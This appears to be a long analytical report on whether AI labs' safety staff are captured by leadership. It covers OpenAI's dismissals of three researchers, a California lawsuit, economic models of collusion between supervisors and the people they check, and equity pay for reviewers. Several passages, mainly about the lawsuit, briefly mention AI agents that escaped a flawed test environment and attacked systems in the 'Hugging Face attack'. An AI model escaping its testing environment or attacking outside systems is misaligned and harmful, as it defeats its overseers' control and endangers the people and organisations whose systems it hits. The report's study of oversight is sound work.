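OpenAI's public explanation became firmer but not more specific. In a note of 9 October, reproduced in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had repeatedly violated policies, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal,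 but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to go ahead with its plans for outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, protect discussion between its staff and outside experts, and set clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations. Their recommendations did not include getting their jobs back. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, an easy statement for it to make.

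Nobody outside the dispute can yet check the most important facts. OpenAI hasn't published the rules it says the three broke or identified the information it says they mishandled, and it hasn't publicly accused them of being The Information's source. Employers often keep such details private, so the silence alone is weak evidence for either side. The three also say they never received a written explanation, which is more troubling. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done. The deleted messages also leave a gap in the evidence. Korbak calls disappearing messages a normal security practice in Silicon Valley, but a leaker could also use them to hide evidence.

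OpenAI had an ordinary reason to investigate, since a news site had published what looked like details of an unreleased design. It had also tolerated a lot of public dissent. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". The petition had 394 signatures, so signing it can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. But Korbak had argued for giving METR more access, and both he and Balesni had helped to investigate an incident that badly embarrassed the company. They would have been the obvious people to dismiss if OpenAI had wanted to discourage close contact with outsiders.

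Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that many of their colleagues also broke, and leadership may have enforced it against the people it found most inconvenient. The best test would be to compare the three with the other employees the investigators interviewed. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if some of those employees had also used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI had treated everyone who did so the same way. The company has this information and could show it to its board's Safety and Security Committee without publishing it.

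No one claims that Korbak or his colleagues changed a finding to please leadership, so the dismissals aren't direct evidence of capture. Their effect on the people who stayed may matter more. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so publicly. An employee who can't tell which conversation got Korbak dismissed has reason to be more careful, even if she doesn't know that the dismissals were unfair.

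Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. They also wanted the company to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to back away from METR. In the simplest sense this hasn't happened, since OpenAI agreed in November to admit assessors from four organisations, including METR. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

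### David Robinson and the California lawsuit

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September, before the company dismissed the three researchers. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

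Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes regular failures inevitable and that the failures get worse as models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as writing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", and he thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

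Few people were better placed than Robinson to see whether leadership interfered with safety findings. In press accounts of his essay, he criticises the company's whole approach but doesn't allege that anyone altered his reports. He may have considered the reports accurate but objected to releasing the models they covered, in which case the problem was the company's decisions rather than its reporting. He also said he had hired a public relations firm, which shows that he planned his exit carefully but has little bearing on whether he is right.

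On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar complaint about culture in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. He argues that this broke California's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or disrupts the community. He calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 known incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the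 practices he describes. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

No court has tested these claims, and press accounts of the suit don't connect it to the October dismissals. The suit may help most in judging OpenAI's safety unit through the documents it could bring out. Bonta's office says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If safety staff reported the signs and leadership ignored them, the unit did its job but had too little influence. If nobody noticed, the unit may have lacked people, tools or access. If staff noticed but kept quiet because they expected trouble for speaking up, that would look more like capture. Internal messages could show which of these happened, but according to the complaint, OpenAI answered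 the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has gained safety staff from OpenAI, including Leike, and lost some to it, including Scandinaro. The best-known people to leave Anthropic are Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon. Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Coxon resigned that September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Neither resignation shows that Anthropic overruled a particular safety finding. Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both are co-founders, which gives the officer standing with the chief executive but little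 independence from him.

Google DeepMind brought much of its safety research together in February 2024, in a new organisation headed by Anca Dragan. The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell happened earlier and in another part of Google, so they are weak evidence of how Google DeepMind treats its own safety staff. Assessing capture at Google DeepMind would require knowing whether the Launch Review forum has ever held back a model on the safety researchers' advice, and Google's description of the forum doesn't include this information.

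Meta's clearest case is still the Responsible AI team it split up in 2023. The members who moved to generative AI may have kept their methods, but they now worked under managers whose job was to ship it. The team dealt mainly with harms such as bias, so it is only loosely comparable to Superalignment. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the safety team was already small when three people who had worked on it announced their departures around the turn of 2026. Losing three people from a small team could matter more than losing eight from a large one, but xAI has said too little about the team's size and duties for outsiders to judge.

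OpenAI gave its safety teams memorable names and announced them publicly, so journalists noticed when they closed. A lab that never announces a team can dissolve it without anyone outside finding out. Former OpenAI employees have also been unusually willing to talk, and the company's fame makes its staff changes news. The evidence above is therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI treats its safety staff worst. A fair comparison would need the number of safety staff at each lab in each year, how many left and how many moved to other work, and the same figures for other researchers. None of the five companies is known to publish these figures.

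## Why would a safety unit come to see things as its leadership does?

The resignations and dismissals at the labs provide little information about the reviewers who stayed or how they reached their findings. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a more general version of these reviewers' position, in which an owner relies on a checker to report on a manager, and the checker and manager can do each other favours. The models are simple and weren't designed for AI labs, but they are useful for working out how large the reward for honest reporting has to be, and why a reviewer might slant her findings when nobody has offered her anything.

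### Hiding evidence in return for a favour

The best-known model is by the economist Jean Tirole, who circulated it as a working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, in 1985 and published a revised version in 1986. In it, an agent works for a principal, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty, which the owner can't observe himself.

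If the engineer and the worker can't trade favours, a fixed wage is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer earns the same whatever he writes. This changes if the worker can secretly offer the engineer something. The worker loses pay when the engineer reports faults, so he would give up part of that pay to have fewer reported. In Tirole's worst case, where the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

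Tirole expected most such favours to take forms other than money. As evidence of these alliances, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information from them about their workshops.

In a lab, the board or the public is the principal, the safety unit is the supervisor and leadership is the agent. The 1986 version also assumes that the supervisor either finds proof or finds nothing, and that she can hide proof but can't forge it. These assumptions roughly fit a test log that shows a model breaking into a well-defended system. A reviewer could leave the log out of her report to the board, but she would struggle to invent one.

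The comparison fits less well in other respects. A foreman ranks above the workers he watches, but a safety unit ranks below the leadership it checks. Leadership sets the unit's pay, so it can reward a reviewer openly through an ordinary promotion. The principal is also weaker in a lab, because OpenAI's two boards largely overlap and the public has no contract with the reviewers. Leadership often sees the evidence first and makes the release decision itself, but it might want to suppress a written finding that would reach the board, a regulator or the press.

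### How much does honesty have to pay?

Suppose a finding would delay a release, and that suppressing it is worth D to leadership. Leadership would then spend anything up to D on a favour for the reviewer. Part of that value disappears on the way, because secret favours are awkward to arrange. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, follows earlier work in using k for the efficiency of the favour: one that costs leadership t is worth kt to the reviewer. The best possible offer is therefore worth kD to her. Let R stand for how much better off she would be reporting than staying silent if there were no favour. She reports honestly when

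R ≥ kD

Suppose reported evidence would cost leadership 10 (D), and each unit leadership spends on a favour is worth 0.5 to the reviewer (k). The board's reward for producing evidence (R) then has to be at least 5. If R is only 3, leadership can offer a favour that costs it 8 and is worth 4 to the reviewer. She gains 1 by keeping quiet, and leadership still comes out 2 ahead. If R is 5, leadership would have to spend the full 10 to match it, so it has nothing to gain from the bargain. The board pays only when the reviewer produces evidence, so if she finds some in one review out of five, a reward of 5 costs the board an average of 1 per review.

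R covers everything that changes for the reviewer when she reports, including any harm she expects to suffer. If the board offers her 5 but she expects to lose 4 in future promotions, R is 1. The board could restore R to 5 by raising its offer to 9, but protecting her from retaliation would have the same effect and cost less. Whistleblower awards and penalties for concealing evidence also raise R.

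Other remedies lower k by making favours harder to deliver. A board could take control of reviewers' promotions away from leadership, or require a cooling-off period before a reviewer can move to a product team. Fixed terms and rotation can also lower k. Tirole argued that long relationships help alliances survive, and suggested this as one reason organisations hire consulting firms and governments move civil servants between posts. If rotation cut k to 0.2, a reward of 2 would be enough. But newcomers know less about what they are checking, and in Suzuki's model a supervisor who finds proof less often is less useful to the principal.

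Rules can also limit what a reviewer is able to hide. Tirole predicted that organisations exposed to these alliances would come to rely on impersonal rules and give people in the middle less discretion than they could in principle. A lab could limit a reviewer's discretion by sending automated test scores to the board and to leadership at the same time.

The arithmetic probably underestimates how easily a lab's leadership could win over its safety unit. Suzuki assumes that k is at most 1, which makes sense for cash bribes. But leadership may give up very little by granting a title or a place on an exciting project, which may mean a great deal to the person who gets it. If leadership gives up 1 and the recipient values the favour at 4, k is 4, at least while leadership still has titles to give. A threat can take even less from leadership, which never has to carry it out if it works. k also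 varies, so a board couldn't measure it once and rely on the result. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, derives k from the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's aversion to risk. A favour that wouldn't tempt anyone over a minor update might tempt someone over a flagship model.

Reviewers can also avoid finding the evidence in the first place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour for not monitoring at all. In a lab, this might mean dropping an expensive test because the schedule is tight. That would be much harder to detect than a missing test log, because no log would have been created and a tight schedule is a good reason to drop a test.

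A board that breaks its own rules makes all of this worse. Suzuki considers a principal who rewrites the manager's contract after reading the supervisor's report. The manager expects this and bids for the supervisor's silence, so the principal has to outbid him. Having a supervisor can then distort the manager's work more than having none.

### An informed insider and an independent outsider

Boards can rely on outsiders as well as insiders. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company whose shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The shareholders may do best to use the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

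To see why this could work, take the numbers above and suppose outsiders re-examine three reviews in ten, chosen at random, and always find what the reviewer hid. Leadership's expected gain from suppression drops from 10 to 7, so its best offer is now worth 3.5 to the reviewer. If getting caught would leave her worse off by 5, she also expects to lose 1.5 by staying silent. A reward of 2 is then enough to keep her honest, where it previously took 5. Leadership mustn't know in advance which reviews the outsiders will pick, or it could save its favours for the others.

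Kofman and Lawarree also conclude that punishing the manager more harshly raises the bribe he is willing to offer, and so raises the cost of keeping the auditor honest. If a new fine doubled D to 20, the reward in the original example would have to rise from 5 to 10. The heaviest possible penalty is therefore not the best one, even when auditing is free. Very light penalties don't work either, because auditors are useful only when the manager has a lot to lose. A legislature that raises fines for AI companies may also need to strengthen protections for the companies' reviewers.

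In the model, external auditors never collude, which is a strong assumption for AI. The outside organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 work on terms the company negotiated, and they presumably want to be invited back. Their k is probably lower than an employee's but not zero. They may also miss things that an employee would spot, which is a reason to keep the insider. She knows where the awkward results are, and she has more incentive to mention them if someone else might find them anyway.

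### Agreeing with the boss

Leadership can sincerely want to know how dangerous a model is and still hear mostly its own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen when a firm uses subjective appraisal, where managers judge the quality of work themselves.

*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss wants to estimate some number and hires a worker to investigate it. The harder she tries, the more accurate her estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so he can only encourage effort by paying her more the closer her estimate comes to his. This works quite well if she knows nothing about his opinion, because both estimates tend to lie near the truth and careful work brings hers closer to his. But if she can find out what he thinks, she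 earns more by moving her estimate towards his. For example, if her tests suggest a 30% chance that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold, and she knows that her boss would put it at 5%, she earns the most by reporting 5%.

Severe AI risks fit this model well. If a lab holds an AI model back, it never learns what would have happened after release. If it releases the model and nothing goes wrong, a 5% estimate of the risk and a 30% estimate could both still be right. A narrower question, such as whether the model can complete a given hacking task, has an answer that anyone can check, so there is less room to reward agreement with leadership. Nyman and Cummins, in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, find that employees competing for promotion similarly become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later.

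Hanson reasonably objects that a boss in this model should hide his opinion until the last moment, since revealing it removes the worker's reason to investigate. But real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests they do this because their own bosses would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with him. At AI labs, leadership's views on AI risk are rarely secret, and the chief executives of several labs publish theirs, so a reviewer there can easily tell which conclusions would match them.

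One response is to stop paying for performance. Prendergast shows that this may be a firm's best choice because it keeps workers honest, although the firm then loses a way to encourage effort. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly expect firms with biased managers to make pay less sensitive to performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic rule. Having a committee appraise reviewers would also reduce the influence of any one manager's opinion, unless its members all defer to the same person.

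*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and a truthful report, so the conflict between the two isn't inevitable. But this result is about optimal contracts, and an annual performance review is much cruder.

### Working for a reputation

Reviewers also care what potential employers think of them. The economist Bengt Holmström built a model of these career concerns, best known in its 1999 version. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in that version without changing the main results.

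In the simplest version, a worker's output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and nobody, including the worker, knows her ability exactly. After each result, employers revise their estimate of her ability, and her next wage depends on that estimate. If their first impression and a new result are equally reliable, each gets half the weight, so one extra unit of output raises her estimated ability by half a unit. She therefore has a reason to work hard even if her current pay is fixed. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it when they estimate her ability, but she has to keep it up because they would take a drop in output as a sign of low ability.

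A reviewer's incentive to manage her reputation fades as employers get to know her. By the ninth equally reliable result, a new one carries only a tenth of the weight in their judgment of her. A junior reviewer therefore has a stronger incentive than a famous one. The seniority of a lab's safety head is an incomplete sign of independence, because the people who write the first draft of the findings may be much more junior.

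Workers in Holmström's model respond to career incentives by working harder, but a safety reviewer can also change what she reports. Which way she leans depends on whose opinion matters for her next job. Anyone who judges her by results can be unfair without meaning to. Suppose she objects to a model with a 5% chance of causing serious harm and leadership releases it anyway. There is a 95% chance that no serious harm occurs and she looks mistaken, even if her estimate was right. She therefore has a reason to stay quiet about unlikely disasters, even though guarding against them is a large part of a safety unit's purpose.

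Career pressure can also favour disagreement. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe people who defy instructions in order to seem talented, which can happen when only they know how good their information is. A reviewer might likewise overstate a danger to seem perceptive. Studies of promotion and the revolving door in other fields are a better guide than theory to whether labs have more reviewers of this kind or more yes-men.

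### Soft evidence, norms and belief

Tirole's 1986 model assumes hard evidence, but much of a safety unit's evidence is soft. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment or belief as an example of soft information. A test score is hard, but whether the testers did enough to bring out everything the AI model can do is largely a matter of opinion. With soft evidence a reviewer can exaggerate as well as conceal, so a bonus for bad news might just produce more bad news. The basic logic still partly holds, since Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that their soft-information model leads to the same contract as a simple model with hard evidence and costly favours. But a board would find it much harder to tell whether it was getting the honest reports it was paying for.

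The basic model of principal, supervisor and agent also leaves out professional norms. Many people would report a dangerous result without a reward. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a company that can't tell its honest auditors from its dishonest ones. To stop the dishonest ones taking bribes, it has to pay both groups for refusing. If nine reviewers in ten would have reported anyway, a reward of 5 for each of the ten costs 50 and changes the behaviour of only one. A lab might do better to spend the money on recruiting and training people with strong norms, as long as the leadership they will be checking doesn't choose them. Some later work, such as Vafai (2017), adds morals to the model.

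The most serious omission from these models is sincere belief in the company's mission. In all of them, the reviewer knows one thing and may report another. But someone who joined a lab because she thinks the world is safer if that lab stays ahead of its rivals may read an ambiguous result as reassuring and report exactly what she thinks. Raising R won't change her report, because she already believes it is honest, and lowering k won't either, because nobody has done her a favour. An outside check can still help, but only if the outsiders don't share her belief.

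## Does paying safety staff in equity bias their judgement?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay their staff largely in equity, which gives safety staff a financial interest in the conclusions they reach. Paying them in cash would remove only part of this conflict of interest, because they could still lose a great deal if they lost their jobs.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic own

Neither company is known to publish separate pay figures for its safety staff, so the best figures cover whole workforces. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal analysis reprinted by Hindustan Times.

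Shares made up about two thirds of staff pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. Its accounts recorded £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share-based pay for an average of 110 staff, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). The average package was about $3.1 million, but Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) points out that the London office also employs people in sales and marketing, who presumably earn less than the researchers.

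Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 a share. At that price, its employees held equity worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million across 5,300 people, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. This includes options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and stock units, which become shares once an employee meets certain conditions. The average does not subtract the $2.91 a share that option holders have to pay, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*, though this makes little difference at $83 a share.

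How equity is spread among employees matters more. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, that about 600 Anthropic employees hold more than $100 million each and 96% hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra counts only vested equity, at a slightly lower valuation, and estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Both estimates come from models, because Anthropic's filing doesn't give individual holdings.

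Much of this equity has yet to vest. Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The 1.03 billion stock units hadn't met their service condition by the day of the listing. If the vested proportion of the options stayed the same, about 60% of the combined value was still unvested at $83 a share. Employees who left would have lost a smaller part of their total wealth, because this figure excludes shares they already owned outright.

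OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so its staff mostly depend on company-organised sales to cash out their shares. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to the Chinese technology outlet 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and only people who had held their shares for two years could take part. A further sale in 2026 raised about $7 billion, according to insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*.

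In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Since the company's listing, staff other than the founders have been able to sell 10% of their holdings, and they can sell another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. For later sales, most will have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will then have to wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also stops a reviewer who sees an alarming test result from quickly selling her shares before she reports it.

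### What a warning could cost

Suppose a reviewer holds $1.0 million in vested shares and $1.5 million in unvested shares. She is considering a warning that would delay a release. If she gives it, the share price will fall by 5%, and there is a 10% chance that leadership will dismiss her. If dismissed, she would keep her vested shares and lose the rest. These numbers are invented.

The lower share price costs her 5% of $2.5 million, or $125,000. Her unvested shares are worth $1.425 million after the price falls, and the expected cost of dismissal is 10% of that, or $142,500. In total, the warning costs her $267,500 on average.

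| How the company pays her | Loss from the lower share price | Expected loss from dismissal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, with the unvested part lost on dismissal | $125,000 | $142,500 | $267,500 |
| Cash of the same value, on the same schedule | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Shares, with the unvested part kept on dismissal | $125,000 | $0 | $125,000 |

Replacing her equity with cash on the same vesting schedule removes less than half of the cost. The expected loss from dismissal rises slightly, because the cash doesn't shrink when the share price falls. To eliminate the cost, the company would also have to let her keep the unvested cash if it dismissed her.

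Unvested shares can tie someone to a company more tightly than the same sum in future salary. Suppose the $1.5 million in shares was worth $500,000 when the company granted it. If she lost her job, another employer might offer her a new grant of $500,000, but it would have no reason to make up the other $1 million. A reviewer on a cash salary has no such gain to lose. Increases of this size do happen. Anthropic's staff sold shares at $25.91 in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The listing price seven months later was more than three times as high.

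The 5% fall in the example is not large for these shares. Anthropic's fell by about 13% between the opening and the close on their first day of trading. Someone used to such swings may not think much about 5%, although causing the fall herself could feel different.

Equity can also give a safety employee a reason to speak up, since a serious accident would lower the share price. If a warning would lower the price by 5%, and staying silent carried a 10% chance of an accident that halved it, the expected losses would be equal and her shares would give her no reason to prefer either choice. But her shares can't lose more than their whole value, however many other people an accident harms, and she may have sold them by the time it happens. Equity therefore gives her too little reason to worry about the catastrophes that safety units exist to prevent.

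### Does money change what people believe?

The example assumes that the reviewer knows what she has found and only has to decide whether to report it. Experiments on auditing suggest that a conflict of interest can also affect what she believes she has found.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave people the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or seller, and others played an auditor for one of them. The sellers' auditors publicly valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did. The researchers then asked for private estimates and paid people for accuracy. This gave anyone slanting a valuation on purpose a reason to stop, but the gap remained, so the participants apparently believed their biased figures. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein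 and Moore, described an experiment of this kind and put the gap between the private estimates at about 30%.

The same article describes a study in which 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

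These experiments support the worry about equity, but they also weaken the case that paying cash instead would solve the problem. The professional auditors were biased even though they only had to imagine a client and no shares depended on their answers. A reviewer on a cash salary still works for the lab, so some of the bias would probably remain. The experiments don't show how much bias a large shareholding would add. They also involved a single sitting, whereas a reviewer works on a model for months with colleagues who can challenge her.

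A study of general counsel comes closer to the situation of a well-paid employee. These are the chief lawyers who are supposed to keep their companies within the law while working for the chief executive. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), Justin Hopkins, Edward Maydew and Mohan Venkatachalam found that companies with highly paid general counsel had lower-quality financial reporting and more aggressive accounting. High pay may have made the lawyers more willing to go along with this. But a company that wants aggressive accounting may also pay more for a lawyer who is good at defending it, and comparing companies can't fully separate the two explanations. The study is also more about high pay than about the choice between cash and shares. If a reviewer goes easy on leadership because she will never earn as much elsewhere, paying her the same amount in cash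 instead of shares won't help much.

### The proposal to pay reviewers in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash rather than equity. He argued that nearly everyone responsible for warning of danger stood to lose huge sums by doing so, because their equity would probably fall in value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Job adverts for safety roles at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered equity.

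The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied with the strongest objection he knew of to paying risk evaluators in cash. If an evaluator owns as much equity as her colleagues, she loses money along with them when she stops a release, which makes her warning more credible. Colleagues are also more likely to accept a painful decision from someone they see as one of them than from a member of a separate safety group. Greenblatt thought it mattered a great deal whether the main danger was evaluators failing to raise the alarm or the rest of the company ignoring it. He still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

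One reply was that none of this should matter. An evaluator should estimate the risk, and the company should then take the action it set out in advance, whatever the estimate cost her. On this view, if the outcome depends on how loyal she seems, the company's risk management is already broken. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect companies to work that way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks support his doubt, since they leave the final decision to leadership's judgement.

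Greenblatt's objection leaves out another drawback of the costly signal. Shared equity makes each warning more convincing by making warnings rarer. In the example, a reviewer who isn't sure of her finding might not give up $267,500 to report it. Leadership would learn more from each warning but less from the absence of one. Safety units often have to report doubts that fall well short of certainty, so this seems a bad trade.

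The cost of replacing reviewers' equity with cash is a weaker objection than it may appear. One participant in the discussion estimated that doing this for a thousand mid-level engineers and researchers would take about $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of them assess risks. If OpenAI had 50 reviewers and replaced $1.5 million in stock for each, it would need $75 million a year, about 0.6% of the $13 billion in revenue that Világgazdaság gives for 2025. The reviewers might object more than the company would. Someone who had accepted cash at Anthropic in April 2026 would have seen her colleagues' shares more than triple in value by November. Unless the company compensated reviewers for missing such gains, talented researchers would have a reason to choose other work, and those who stayed might resent the arrangement.

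Paying reviewers in cash also requires a company to decide who counts as a reviewer, which is hard when engineers contribute tests and senior managers make the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, make the final decision. Both are co-founders, and Fore puts each one's stake at about $19.9 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. Even if they count only the fifth of their equity that they haven't pledged to give away, each would lose about $200 million. Paying cash to the people who draft the assessment wouldn't change the co-founders' financial interest in the decision.

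One less conventional suggestion in the discussion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and events rarely prove a warning right if the company heeds it. Another was equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would give reviewers a better goal, but someone would have to decide when AI had met that condition, and the money might come too late to influence anyone's work.

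One safety-minded person who was about to join Anthropic decided to accept equity for the time being. He acknowledged that it could bias him but valued the freedom and security the money would bring, and he planned to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also noted that a cash salary can make people reluctant to cause trouble. His point about freedom has some merit, because a reviewer who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to be dismissed, which may not be true of one with only a salary and a large mortgage.

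### Speaking out after leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested equity at risk. Vox reported that month that departing employees could lose it if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. The reviewer in the example would have risked losing the $1.0 million she thought she already owned.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that a provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise it unless the promise bound both sides. Even though it was never carried out, the threat may have kept former employees quiet, so their silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had no complaints. Staff still at OpenAI also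 missed the chance to hear any complaints they had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Transformer reported at the time that he said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company in future. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI's reversal meant he should not have had to lose it, but he didn't know that when he refused.

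Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up equity that would have begun to vest at six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the outlet. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but it's unclear how that would bias him. A warning about the whole industry could hurt OpenAI's value, whereas one that damaged Anthropic in particular could help it.

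Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has told staff it is dropping its six-month wait before equity starts to vest. The company was competing with Meta for staff, so the change probably had little to do with safety. Still, a new reviewer who resigns over an objection in her third month no longer has to give up all her equity.

Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some people will speak out at considerable cost, which fits Greenblatt's idea of a costly signal. But it is hard to say how much giving up money helped them persuade anyone. Coxon's resignation post already had more than 115 million views by the time Axios reported on his equity. Both men had also left, while Greenblatt's argument was about evaluators who stay and need their colleagues to accept a decision. We also can't tell from these two cases how many others kept quiet until their shares vested.

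### How banks pay the people who check them

Bank regulators dealt with a similar conflict after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. One principle is that banks should pay risk and financial control staff "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee". A risk officer whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits has a reason to approve its trades. That September the Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, issued standards adding that banks should judge control staff mainly on how well they do their own job, and pay them enough to attract qualified people.

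National and regional regulators also apply the principle. European Union law requires a bank's remuneration committee, or its board if it has none, to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, most of a control employee's pay should be fixed, which limits the influence a bonus can have. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and other regulators told banks in 2010 guidance to base control staff's incentive pay mainly on the objectives of their control work. Banks with stronger risk functions took fewer extreme risks before the crisis, but this doesn't show how much the way those functions' staff were paid contributed.

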